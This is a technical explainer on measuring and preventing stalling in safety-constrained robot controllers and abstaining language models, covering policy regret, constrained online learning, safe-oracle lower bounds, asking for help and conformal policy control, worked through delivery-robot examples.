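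Completion measures count what a robot did. Regret compares that with an estimate of what another controller would have done in its place, which helps separate stalling from justified waiting. For a real robot, the figure to report is *policy regret* against another controller that keeps to the same safety budget. In a simulator, where the engineer knows the true environment, regret against a safe oracle is also worth reporting. Most theoretical papers instead bound *ordinary regret*, which can be zero for a robot that never moves.

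### The doorway example

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define both ordinary and policy regret for a player who picks an action x_t in each round and then suffers a loss f_t. The loss may depend on everything the player has done so far. Compared with the best fixed action *y*, the two measures are

ordinary regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)

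policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret evaluates *y* by replacing only the current action and keeping the player's real history, so it uses the data that occurred. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so it uses the data that *y* would have produced. The two are equal if the player's actions don't affect the environment, as in a replay of recorded pedestrians. If the player chooses at random, both use expected losses.

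Suppose a robot carries parcels through a busy doorway for 1,000 rounds. In each round it either waits or goes. Waiting gives a loss of 0.5 for the delay. Going gives a loss of 1 if people are walking through and 0 if they have stepped aside. People step aside only if they saw the robot move in the previous round.

A robot that waits in all 1,000 rounds has a total loss of 500. People streamed past it in every round, so on the recorded data, going would have given a loss of 1 per round, or 1,000 in total. Waiting is the best fixed action on this data, and the robot's ordinary regret is zero. But if the robot had actually gone in every round, it would have bumped into somebody once, and people would have made way for it in the other 999. Its total loss would have been 1, so the waiting robot's policy regret is 499. One bump in 1,000 rounds is well within a safety budget of 0.01 bumps per round,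 so the waiting robot is stalling.

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret without choosing well. It might be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", as the waiting robot does by keeping the stream going. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts.

Occasionally trying to go doesn't help this robot, because an isolated attempt always meets the stream and incurs a loss of 1. Arora and colleagues propose holding each action for a batch of τ rounds and learning only from the average loss over the batch. The average loss is 0.1 for ten rounds of going and 0.5 for ten rounds of waiting, so the robot learns that going is better.

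If the world remembers only the last *m* rounds, batches turn an algorithm with ordinary regret R(T) over *T* rounds into one with policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches increase the first term, because the algorithm makes fewer decisions, and shrink the second, which covers the start of each batch, when people are still reacting to the previous action. For a standard algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T, the best batch length gives policy regret that grows as T^(2/3). With two actions and *m* = 1, the bound on policy regret is about 0.43 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.043 after a million. The waiting robot's policy regret is 0.499 per round, so after 1,000 rounds the guarantee barely rules out regret that high.

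No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if its first action can determine the loss in every later round. Suppose one of two actions, taken in the first round, leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, while the other leads to no loss. The robot has no information about which is which. It must choose one of them with a probability of at least a half, and if that one is the bad one, its expected policy regret is at least about half the number of rounds. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because after the first round both actions give the same loss.

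An engineer therefore can't calculate policy regret from a log of the robot's own trips. Somebody has to run the other controller in the same doorway and let people react to it. Alternating controllers every hour may not be enough if regular visitors remember how the robot behaved, so blocks of several days are safer.

### Bounding regret and violations together

The doorway example combined delay and contact into one loss. Methods for *online learning with long-term constraints* treat them separately and are designed to limit both regret and the total violation of a constraint. A bound on regret could guarantee that a controller is useful, which the conformal guarantee does not, but how useful depends on what the controller is compared with.

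In the earlier square, half the steps are quiet, with a loss of 0.02 for going, and half are crowded, with a loss of 0.48. The target is 0.05 and the run lasts 1,200 steps. The table compares a parked robot and a robot that moves at random on 10.4 percent of steps with three comparison controllers.

| Comparison controller | Steps it moves | Regret of the parked robot | Regret of the 10.4% robot |
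|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed chance of moving that meets the target on every step | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Best fixed chance of moving that meets the target on average | 240 | 240 | 115 |
| Best controller that can tell quiet steps from crowded ones | 700 | 700 | 575 |

Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, use the first kind of comparison, a fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. They explain that the field settled on it because Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that, with the second kind, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The weaker comparison makes a guarantee possible, but it also gives zero regret to the robot that moves on 10.4 percent of steps and covers less than a fifth of the distance it could. If a single step allowed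 no movement, the comparison controller would be parked for the entire run.

Against this comparison, Sarkar and Sinha prove that after any number of rounds *t*, regret is at most of order √t, and so is total violation, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that costs and constraints are convex functions with limited slopes, that the set of actions is bounded, and that some action is feasible in every round. They also assume that the learner sees the cost and constraint functions after each choice. This is a strong assumption for a robot, because a robot that stands still doesn't find out what moving would have cost.

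Their algorithm adds a penalty for violation to the cost, and the weight of the penalty grows exponentially with the violation so far. In suitably scaled units, the proof comes down to one inequality:

regret + ½(e^(aQ) − 1) ≤ √t + ½

Here *Q* is at least as large as the total violation, and *a* shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t. The exponential term is never negative, so regret is at most √t + ½. Regret also can't fall below −t/2 in these units, so e^(aQ) is at most about 4t and *Q* is at most log(4t)/a. Even a learner that gained a great deal by breaking the constraint would therefore have a limited total violation.

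With the constants in the proof, the bound on violation only drops below 0.5 per round, the largest violation possible in these units, after about four million rounds, or nearly five days at ten steps a second. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but an engineer can't use the bound to predict how it will do in a ten-minute trial.

A bound also depends on whether rounds below the target can offset rounds above it. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes a total that allows this from the stricter one that Sarkar and Sinha use, which adds up only the excesses. In the square, the controller that moves on all 600 quiet steps and 100 crowded ones has an offsetting total of zero, since its average loss equals the target of 0.05. Its strict total is 43, because each crowded crossing exceeds the target by 0.43. The parked robot's strict total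 is zero, so that measure ranks it above the moving controller, which is the best one for an average budget.

Researchers long believed that when actions have two or more dimensions, an algorithm with regret of order √T must also have strict violation of order √T in the worst case. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) refutes this for two dimensions by showing that an existing algorithm keeps violation to order T^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is a violation of 100 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

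When constraints vary at random, many of the bounds hold only for the expected violation. According to *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026), the simple way to get a bound that holds with a chosen confidence is to divide the bound on expected violation by the allowed chance of failure. For 95 percent confidence, the resulting bound is 20 times larger.

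Another way to avoid the 2009 result is to measure regret against only a fraction of the best reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) gives this fraction as ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the *Slater margin*, the largest margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. If the target loss is 0.05 and a parked robot has no loss, ρ is 0.05 and the fraction is 4.8 percent. A robot could then make less than a twentieth of the possible progress and still have no regret by this measure.

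### Learning in a CMDP from a safe start

In constrained Markov decision processes, regret is usually measured against a policy that can react to what it observes, which is harder to match by doing nothing. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm whose regret and constraint violation both grow as √T over *T* episodes if some policy satisfies the constraints by a margin, and as T^(3/4) otherwise. Ignoring constants, these rates give 100 and 1,000 over 10,000 episodes.

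These bounds permit violations during learning. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require the expected cost to stay within budget in every episode, with high probability over the whole run. The learner starts with one policy it knows to be safe and mixes it with policies it wants to try. Before each episode, it runs the safe policy with probability

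(w − d) / (w − b),

where *d* is the cost budget, *b* is an upper limit on the safe policy's cost, and *w* is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If *w* is no larger than *d*, it simply runs the new policy.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 25 and episodes of 100 steps, so an untried route could cost up to 100. If its safe policy is to stop, at no cost, it tries the new route in a quarter of episodes, for an expected cost of at most 25. If its safe policy already costs 24, it can try the new route in only one episode in 76. Stopping is the better starting policy because it leaves the whole budget for trying the new route. When the estimated cost of that route falls to 50, the robot that starts by stopping takes it in half of all episodes, and when the estimate falls to 20, it takes it in every episode.

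Zuo and Stradi use this in an algorithm that first looks for a policy with a large safety margin and then learns the task from there. Its regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(ρ₀ρ),

where ρ₀ is the margin of the policy it starts with and ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. With a million episodes, a starting margin of 0.01 and a largest margin of 0.5, this gives 2,000 + 200 = 2,200. The best bound for an algorithm that keeps its original safe policy is √T/ρ₀, or 100,000. (These figures leave out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem.) They also prove that no algorithm that stays safe can improve on how regret depends on *T*, ρ₀ and ρ, except by logarithmic factors.

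The analysis assumes that the environment always responds to actions in the same way, but the losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. The comparison policy follows its own path through each episode, so this kind of regret accounts for people who would have stepped aside during a crossing. It would not account for people who take weeks to learn that the robot moves, because it scores the comparison policy using the losses that occurred.

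### Counting abstentions

A system that answers questions can stall by declining to answer. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) study a language model that answers when a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". Users rate only the answers they receive. The authors aim to keep the *selective risk*, the share of given answers that are wrong, at or below a target α.

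Selective risk, like loss per completed trip, is undefined for a system that does nothing. Lee and colleagues set it to the target α in that case, so a model that always abstains meets the target exactly.

They deal with this by adding abstention to the loss that the learning algorithm minimises. With a weight *w* on errors, the loss for each question is

- 0 for a correct answer,
- w/(1 + w) for a wrong answer,
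- (1 + wα)/(1 + w) for "I don't know".

Answering then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of an error is below α + 1/w. With a target of 10 percent and *w* = 100, the model should answer if its chance of error is below 11 percent. A larger weight moves this limit closer to the target, but it also lowers the loss for "I don't know", which weakens the incentive to answer.

Their main lemma limits the number of wrong answers above the target to

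[number of answers + (1 + w) × regret] / w.

For 10,000 questions, *w* would be √10,000 = 100. A model that answers every question and has a regret of 100 would then make at most 201 more errors than the target allows, which puts its error rate at most about two percentage points above the target.

Regret also penalizes abstaining. Suppose some fixed threshold would answer all of 10,000 questions with 5 percent errors. A model that always abstains has a regret of about 594 against it. If the threshold's error rate were exactly 10 percent, that regret would be only 99, which is within the √T, here 100, that such an algorithm is allowed. So the regret bound rules out always abstaining only if the model could answer many questions with an error rate clearly below the target.

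This is ordinary regret, and it has the same weakness as in the doorway example. If users stop asking a silent model easy questions, only harder questions will remain, and its silence will look sensible.

Lee and colleagues speed up learning by using an answer given at one threshold to learn what would have happened at every other threshold that would have let it through. An abstention doesn't reveal whether the withheld answer was right. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study the same difficulty when mistakes can be catastrophic. Their agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be hugely negative. They prove that the agent's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds if situations come from a fixed distribution and similar situations have similar rewards.

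They also show when this is impossible. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 situations, all very unlike the familiar one in which acting is known to be good. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose 998 every time. The agent's regret is 1,000 in the first case if it never acts, and at least 998 in the second if it acts even once. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent can't learn which case it is in by waiting.

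### Regret against a safe oracle

Saligrama (2026) asks the same question in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* about machines whose every action may use up some of their safety margin. The learning controller does not initially know its environment, so it must keep the chance of any violation below a fixed limit in every environment that is plausible at the start. Saligrama measures its regret against a safe oracle, which knows the true environment and must meet the same limit there.

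Suppose a machine may be healthy or worn. The oracle runs a healthy machine at full power, but the learner can do that only once it has strong evidence that the machine isn't worn. Saligrama uses *commitment* to mean the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if the machine were worn. The learner needs the evidence before that action, because anything the action reveals comes too late.

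His example is a machine with limited *thermal headroom*, the amount of heating it can still take. At each step the controller picks a command *u* between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of *u*. The headroom starts at 1 and never recovers. Each step uses θu² of it, where the wear θ is 0 for a healthy machine and 0.01 for a worn one. After each step the controller reads θu plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The run lasts 10,000 steps, and the chance of overheating must be at most 1 in 10,000², or one in 100 million.

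At full command, a worn machine uses up its headroom in 100 steps. A command of 0.1 spreads the same heating over the whole run and earns 1,000, the most that any safe plan for a worn machine can earn. The oracle for a healthy machine earns 10,000, a gap of 9,000.

Evidence comes in *nats*, where *n* nats correspond to typical odds of about e^n to 1 in favour of the true explanation. Each step supplies

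(0.01u)² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.005u² nats.

Before the controller commits, the squares of its commands can sum to at most 100, so it can collect at most 0.5 nats of evidence. It needs about log(10,000²) = 18.4 nats to reliably run a healthy machine at full power while almost never doing so on a worn one. Collecting that much would take almost 3,700 steps at full command, but a worn machine would overheat after 100. Lower commands don't help, because they reduce the evidence by the same factor as the heating.

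The average of a hundred full-power readings has a standard error of 0.01, which equals the difference between the two machines, so few engineers would risk a machine on that evidence.

Saligrama's theorem turns this into a lower limit on the regret of every controller that meets the safety requirement. In its simpler form, the limit for a healthy machine is

9,000 × (½e^(−0.5) − 10^(−8)) − 10,000 × 10^(−8) ≈ 2,729.

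The inputs match the lemmas behind the theorem. The information lemma gives the 0.5 nats, the value calculation gives a gap of 10,000 − 1,000, and the allowed chance of committing on a worn machine is 10^(−8) because committing there means overheating. The last term accounts for any extra reward from runs that break the safety rule.

But 2,729 is much too low as a lower bound on regret. The factor ½e^(−0.5) comes from a convenient inequality, and the theorem also has an exact form. With 0.5 nats and a one-in-100-million limit on the chance of overheating a worn machine, a controller can commit on a healthy machine in at most about 3.5 percent of runs. Regret is then at least 0.9645 × 9,000, or about 8,680. Even if the allowed chance of overheating were 5 percent, the same calculation would give about 5,100.

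A controller that always uses a command of 0.1 has a regret of 9,000 on a healthy machine, but no controller that meets the safety requirement could lower that by more than about 320. A controller that leaves the machine switched off has a regret of 10,000, and at least 1,000 of that comes from stalling. Regret against a safe oracle includes regret caused by not knowing the environment, so it should appear next to a lower limit for controllers that meet the safety requirement, or next to the regret of the best controller with the same information.

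The theorem does not cover most of the controllers described so far. It applies when the chance of *any* violation has to be tiny, whereas conformal controllers and CMDPs usually have a budget for accumulated harm. Saligrama notes that such a budget can allow the risky experiments that his safety rule forbids. If a machine overheats, there may be no second try, but a robot that is allowed to brush against somebody ten times in 1,000 steps can find out whether people make way.

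### What lets a safe controller catch up

Changing the measurements can remove the obstacle. Suppose the controller could read the remaining headroom directly, with the same noise. Commands that would use up half of a worn machine's headroom leave a healthy machine's headroom intact, so the two would differ by 0.5, or five standard deviations. Each reading would then provide 12.5 nats, and two would be enough. Headroom that recovers over time also helps, because the controller can keep testing.

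Partial evidence can be useful too. Saligrama simulates a system with eight components, one of which has a fault. The controller can safely inspect the components one at a time for 36 rounds before it has to act. It then protects every component it hasn't ruled out, and the more it protects, the less it earns. Protecting all eight earns an average reward of 0.16 per round, and the oracle earns 1. The learning controller narrows the candidates to 3.6 components on average and earns 0.39, which closes 27.6 percent of the gap between protecting all eight and the oracle.

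He gives a sufficient condition for full recovery that relies on a safe, repeatable experiment. The unknown quantity must stay fixed, and the experiment must be informative and return the system to a state from which the controller can safely run the experiment again. The reward lost through caution must also shrink as the controller's estimate approaches the truth. If every experiment supplies at least a fixed amount of information and the lost reward is at most proportional to the error in the estimate, regret over *T* episodes grows only as √(T log T), so the average regret per episode tends to zero.

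Braking meets this condition. In each episode the controller chooses the initial speed of a vehicle one unit of distance from a wall, and the vehicle then brakes as hard as it can. The reward is the initial speed. The vehicle's braking efficiency is 1, but the controller is given only a range of 0.5 to 1.5. An oracle would start at √2 ≈ 1.41, the fastest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time. A controller that always assumes an efficiency of 0.5 starts at 1.00 and earns about 2,070 less reward than the oracle over 5,000 episodes.

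Each stop keeps the vehicle safe and also gives the controller a noisy measurement of the braking efficiency. Saligrama's controller subtracts a safety margin from its estimate of that efficiency and uses the result to choose the next speed. With his settings and an accurate estimate, the margin shrinks to 0.19 after 100 episodes and 0.06 after 1,000, which allows speeds of about 1.27 and 1.37. The chance of hitting the wall at any point in the 5,000 episodes is at most one in 25 million.

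The margin is essential because a controller that uses its estimate without one overestimates the brakes half the time. More data makes the overshoot smaller but no less likely. By the eleventh episode, such a controller has an 82 percent chance of having failed to stop in time at least once.

The proof covers a single unknown number, where the engineer knows whether it is safer to guess high or low, and it requires a reset after every episode. A delivery robot can drive back to its starting point after each crossing, but it can't reset the crowd it has just learned about, which will have moved.

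## How to design a controller that keeps working

A designer can do a good deal to prevent stalling before any test begins. The first thing to consider is the set of actions available to the controller, because no objective or training method can select a useful action that isn't in it.

### More options than fast and slow

The simulated conveyor belt had only one control, its speed, so it could reduce failures only by doing less work. The crowd robot that Lekeufack and colleagues tested could choose among many smooth paths, so a more cautious setting could make it go around a group of people instead of staying stopped in front of them.

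A safer way to make progress can let a controller achieve more within the same safety budget. For example, a robot with a target average loss of 0.05 might repeatedly choose how to cover the next stretch of a square. Going straight gives 10 units of progress and a loss of 0.20, a detour gives 6 units and a loss of 0.04, and waiting gives no progress and no loss. If the robot can only go straight or wait, it can go straight on a quarter of its decisions, for an average progress of 2.5. If it can also detour, it can take 15 detours for every direct crossing, which raises its average progress to 6.25 while keeping its average loss at 0.05.

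The safer option can be a change of posture instead of another route. *CALM* (2026) estimates how likely people are to intervene as a robot with an arm approaches them, separately for each arm position. In its planning example, the robot starts 3.5 metres away with its arm straight and must keep that probability at or below 20 percent throughout. One planner stops at the limit for a straight arm. Another can stop, change the arm position, and continue if the new position allows a closer approach. The scoring rule gives a small penalty for the change, which the benefit outweighs if the robot gets about 26 centimetres closer to its target distance.

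Each option added to the controller needs its own safety test. Moving an arm near someone may cause harm that a test of driving would miss, and a rarely used detour may cross a cycle path.

### Maximising utility under a limit on predicted loss

The controller also has to choose well among its options. The version of the conformal controller that Lekeufack and colleagues sketched to include usefulness picks the decision that

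maximises predicted utility, subject to predicted loss ≤ λ_t.

The controller still updates λ from the actual loss. If λ_t is at or below λ_safe, it ignores both predictions and makes a decision known to be safe.

The controller needs the fallback because a faulty predictor could give every option a loss of zero. Every option would then pass at any λ of zero or more, so lowering λ towards zero wouldn't make the robot more careful. The fallback restores the eventually-safe condition, provided the fallback decision is safe where the robot is.

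With accurate predictions, the robot in the square takes detours while λ is between 0.04 and 0.20. Each detour raises λ by 0.01η. When λ reaches 0.20, the robot goes straight once, which lowers λ by 0.15η. The robot therefore settles into the best mixture, which is 15 detours for each direct crossing.

Wrong loss predictions do lasting damage only if they change the order of the options. If the predictor makes every loss five times too high, λ rises until the detour passes. But if it overestimates only the detour's loss, at 0.30, λ reaches 0.20 first and the robot goes straight. λ then drops, so the detour never passes and average progress is back at 2.5.

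A bad utility predictor can stop the robot permanently. Suppose the predictor always predicts that a wide gap will open within seconds, and so rates waiting above both routes. The robot then waits at every value of λ, because a higher λ permits more options without changing their ranking. Meanwhile λ builds up, as it did overnight in the empty building, so if an engineer later corrects the predictor, the robot may go straight thousands of times in a row. Capping λ at 0.20, the highest predicted loss of any option, prevents this long run. To detect the predictor's error, the engineer can compare predicted with actual progress and occasionally make the robot try a permitted option that the predictor ranks second.

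### Making completion a requirement

A designer can require progress as well as reward it in the utility function. A robot that has to cover 40 metres at a top speed of 1.5 metres per second needs about 27 seconds. If it had to advance half a metre every second, it could not wait for a gap in the crowd, but a 60-second deadline would leave it about 33 seconds for waiting. Once that time is used up, though, the deadline gives it an incentive to push through the crowd.

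A minimum progress requirement can also be impossible to meet within the safety budget. Suppose the delivery robot can only stop, with a progress of 0 and a cost of 0, or go straight, with a progress of 10 and a cost of 50. To average a progress of 6, it must go straight on 60 percent of episodes, which brings the average cost to 30. A budget of 25 lets it go straight on at most half its episodes, for an average progress of 5, so no policy meets both requirements.

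Training may not reveal the conflict. Suppose the designer uses one multiplier for excess cost and another for missing progress, and updates both with the same step size. If the policy responds immediately, the robot goes straight in about 50.4 percent of episodes on average. It slightly exceeds the budget and falls well short of the required progress, while both multipliers grow without limit. Seeing both rise together is a sign that the requirements may conflict.

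The designer should first look for another behaviour that meets both the progress requirement and the safety budget. In the earlier example, the detour does this, with a progress of 6 and a cost of 20. If no such behaviour exists, the designer should lower the progress requirement. Raising the safety budget would also remove the conflict, but whoever is responsible for the risk to people in the square should make that decision.

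### How reach-avoid learning works

A *reach-avoid* objective requires the robot to reach its goal without first entering an unsafe state. Pan and colleagues want the policy to do this with a probability of at least *p* from every state where some policy can, while using as little energy as possible. From all other states, the policy should make safe arrival as likely as possible, so a robot there can't improve its score by standing still to save energy.

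Their method learns a value *V* for each state *x*:

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ × expected V(next state) } }

On a scale from −1 to 1, *h* is 1 in unsafe states and −1 elsewhere, while *g* is −1 at the goal and positive elsewhere. The formula therefore gives −1 at the goal and 1 in an unsafe state. Negative values spread backwards from the goal and shrink toward zero by the discount factor γ at each step. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever *V* is negative, the probability of reaching the goal safely is at least −*V*.

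This guarantee can be far too pessimistic on long trips. If a robot is certain to arrive in 69 steps and γ is 0.99, *V* is about −0.5, which certifies only a 50 percent probability of success. The method therefore divides −*V* by a *compensation factor*, the average of γ^*T* over successful trips of *T* steps. In this example the factor is also about 0.5, so the estimate rises to the correct 100 percent. The method has to learn this factor from sampled trips, and Pan and colleagues don't treat the corrected estimate as a certified bound.

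Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Update the estimates of *V* and of energy cost, and update the compensation factor from trips that arrived safely.
3. Separate the states where the estimated chance of safe arrival is at least *p* from those where it is lower.
4. Where it is lower, change the policy only to make safe arrival more likely. Elsewhere, also reduce energy use. If the two changes pull in opposite directions, remove from each the part that works against the other.

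Pan and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a version of this training converges to a local optimum of its approximate objective. This doesn't guarantee arrival with probability *p*, but in their tests the robots arrived about as often as, or more often than, robots trained with older methods.

The main new risk is that the requirement treats a collision and a timeout as the same failure to arrive safely. With *p* at 0.5, the value used in the main tests, a robot could meet the requirement while hitting somebody on up to half its trips, so the designer still needs a separate safety budget for collisions.

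The objective also sets no deadline, but RC-PPO, the predecessor by So and colleagues, shows how to add one. It extends the robot's state with a flag that records any unsafe event and an allowance that shrinks as the robot incurs cost. If every step has a cost of 1, the allowance is a time limit. The robot succeeds only if it reaches the goal with the flag clear and the allowance at or above zero. Training covers many starting allowances, and a search that repeatedly halves the range then finds the smallest one that suffices from a given starting point.

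So and colleagues point out that two policies can both miss the goal and receive the same score, even if only one of them is unsafe. A robot that can no longer arrive in time may then gain nothing by staying safe, so the rule that keeps it away from people has to apply regardless of the score.

### Getting out of a stop

Even a well-designed robot will sometimes have to stop, so a designer should plan how it gets going again. CoCoNav, by Guo and colleagues, plans first and checks afterwards, an approach they call "relax-then-verify". This keeps large prediction sets from leaving the planner without a path.

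CoCoNav forecasts pedestrians 12 steps ahead and keeps an error margin for each step, which it widens after misses and narrows after accurate forecasts. Its planner treats these margins as penalties, so it penalises a path through a crowded scene rather than ruling it out. A separate check then accepts the path only if, at every step, the gap between the robot and each forecast pedestrian is at least the required clearance plus the error margin and a small reserve. With a clearance of 0.2 metres, a margin of 0.4 metres and a reserve of 0.05 metres, the gap must be at least 0.65 metres.

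If the path fails, CoCoNav applies the same check to a short list of backup manoeuvres, such as slowing down or braking while turning. It picks from those that pass, favouring a wide gap and smooth motion. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. It always carries out only the first command before planning again, so a stop lasts only until a later plan passes.

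Its safety bound reflects the possibility that braking is unsafe:

share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r_T + share with an untracked pedestrian + share with no certified action

Here δ is the target miss rate of the forecasts, and r_T shrinks slowly as the number of steps *T* grows. By the published formula, going from 10,000 steps to 100 million only halves r_T. If δ is 5 percent, the robot misses a pedestrian on 1 percent of steps, and it has no certified action on 8 percent, the limit is 14 percent plus r_T.

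In a test with eight pedestrians, the check lengthened the average trip from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds and increased the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres. That increase in distance is smaller than the variation between trips, so the check's benefit is uncertain. A planner with penalties so high that they were close to hard constraints took 46.8 seconds.

The backup manoeuvres that Guo and colleagues list don't include retreating. If the main planner keeps proposing a path that fails the check, the robot may stay where it is. So a designer could have the robot move to a safer spot and search for a new route after several failures.

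A stopped robot can also edge forward to test whether people will make room. At 0.2 metres per second, with the brakes and delay from the earlier example, it needs only eight centimetres to stop. Saligrama's recovery theorem also relies on a safe, repeatable experiment of this kind. The test has to last long enough for people to notice, but the robot should give up if they don't respond. Otherwise, edging forward becomes a way of forcing people aside.

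### Asking a person for help

A robot may also be stuck because it doesn't know what somebody wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan from ordinary instructions. The model gives each possible next action a probability, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to produce a set of plausible actions. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

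To set the threshold for a 90 percent hit rate, an engineer could take 99 past instructions with known answers and record the probability the model gave to each right answer. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the robot is told to take a parcel to "the side entrance" of a building with two side entrances. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.44, both pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, only the first passes, so the robot goes there.

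The *help rate* is the share of decisions on which the robot asks for help. KnowNo is designed to ask for as little help as the chosen success rate allows, and smaller sets mean fewer questions. But a robot that asks about everything can also meet a target success rate, because a person makes every decision, just as a parked robot can meet a safety budget by doing nothing. If a robot makes 200 decisions a day and each answer takes three minutes, a help rate of 10 percent takes up an hour of somebody's day, and 50 percent takes up five. Completion figures should therefore come with the help rate and the share of tasks the robot finished alone.

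*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains that poor probability estimates can make a robot ask for help too often, because conformal prediction compensates for them with very large prediction sets. To avoid this, the paper estimates separately what the person wants and which behaviour would fit that wish, and reports a lower help rate as a result.

The guarantee is also harder to apply to long tasks. Ten independent decisions, each with a 90 percent hit rate, would all be right only 35 percent of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the guarantee requires decisions to resemble the calibration cases in a specific way, which is less likely when decisions follow one another. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with this by running complete tasks to test each threshold for asking, so it controls the risk that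 the whole task fails.

According to *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), constant or badly timed interventions add to an operator's workload without improving performance. The robot in the paper learns to predict when help will make a difference from its own situation and the results of earlier requests. Someone must also be free to answer each request, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation checks showed, and the robot needs a safe place to wait.

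### Moving away from a safe policy

An engineer may already have a policy that is safe but too cautious, and a newer one that gets more done but might not be safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe how to move from the first towards the second under a limit on expected loss. The combined policy gives each action a probability proportional to

the smaller of π_new(action) and β × π_safe(action),

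where β sets how far it may depart from the safe policy. A very small β reproduces the safe policy and a very large one the new policy.

The delivery robot shows the effect. Going straight again gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, the detour gives a reward of 6 and a cost of 20, and the budget is 25.

| Policy | Stop | Detour | Go straight | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
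| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| β = 1 | 9% | 82% | 9% | 5.8 | 20.9 |
| β = 5 | 2% | 88% | 10% | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| β = 10 | 2% | 82% | 17% | 6.6 | 24.7 |
| New policy | 1% | 49% | 50% | 7.9 | 34.8 |

The engineer doesn't know these expected costs in advance but has records of the safe policy in use. If the combined policy would take a detour ten times as often as the safe policy did, each recorded detour counts ten times. To allow for the unknown next case, the calibration also adds an imaginary episode with the highest possible cost and the largest weight. The calibration starts with the smallest β and raises it as long as the estimated cost stays within the budget. Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating every candidate's cost and picking the boldest that looks safe, because this favours candidates whose costs are underestimated by chance.

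More data permits a bolder policy. In this example, if the records match the safe policy's probabilities exactly, 100 episodes allow a β of 5, which gives a reward of 6.3, and 1,000 episodes allow a β of about 9.8, which gives 6.6. The best possible policy gives 6.67.

For a target α and a largest possible loss *B*, their theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one recorded case were different. With α = 25, *B* = 50 and an ε of 0.04, the expected cost could reach 26. The theorem uses exact weights, whereas the practical algorithm approximates them. It also limits only the average over all situations, and assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. A crowd that changes its behaviour once the robot starts moving more would break that assumption.

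Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for three prediction tasks and on designing sequences that imitate problems in biology. In the prediction tasks, it kept violations at the target of 20 percent while prediction errors fell, in some cases below those of the unrestricted policy. In the design problems, more than 80 percent of the unrestricted policy's sequences soon became infeasible. Limiting that share made the best designs slightly better, probably because the program wasted fewer trials, but only with limits above 60 percent, which would be far too loose for a robot among people. A related method for filtering medical answers kept the share of false claims within its limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. None of these tests involved a robot moving through a crowd.

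The method doesn't guarantee any gain in reward. If the calibration finds no larger β that passes, the robot keeps its safe policy. If the new policy is no more useful than the safe one, moving towards it doesn't help.

It also can't help a robot whose safe policy is to stay parked. The theorem requires each policy to give some probability to every action the others might take, and a robot that never crosses produces no data about crossing. Even if it crossed once in 1,000 episodes on average, there would be about a 90 percent chance that 100 recorded episodes contained no crossing. Stopping was the best starting policy in Zuo and Stradi's method because it left the whole budget for experiments, but here the engineer needs a safe policy that already performs part of the task.

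### Whether pressure for progress erodes safety

Pressure to finish can make a robot take more risks, especially if the designer adds progress and harm together in a single score. If a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 5, the robot gains by hitting somebody whenever that is the only way to deliver. A larger penalty makes such collisions rarer, but it may also make the robot freeze.

A separate safety limit stops the controller from trading safety for progress. In the proposal by Lekeufack and colleagues, for instance, the controller uses utility only to rank the options that have passed the limit on predicted loss, and only measured loss changes λ. If the fallback is safe, the bound on average loss holds however strongly the designer values progress.

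The objection is still partly right, because a robot that works harder uses more of its budget. A robot that used to stall, with an average loss of 0.001, may now average 0.05. That is still within the limit its designer promised, but people in the square will experience 50 times as much harm as before. Anyone who agreed to a generous budget because the old robot rarely used it should reconsider that budget before the new robot starts work.

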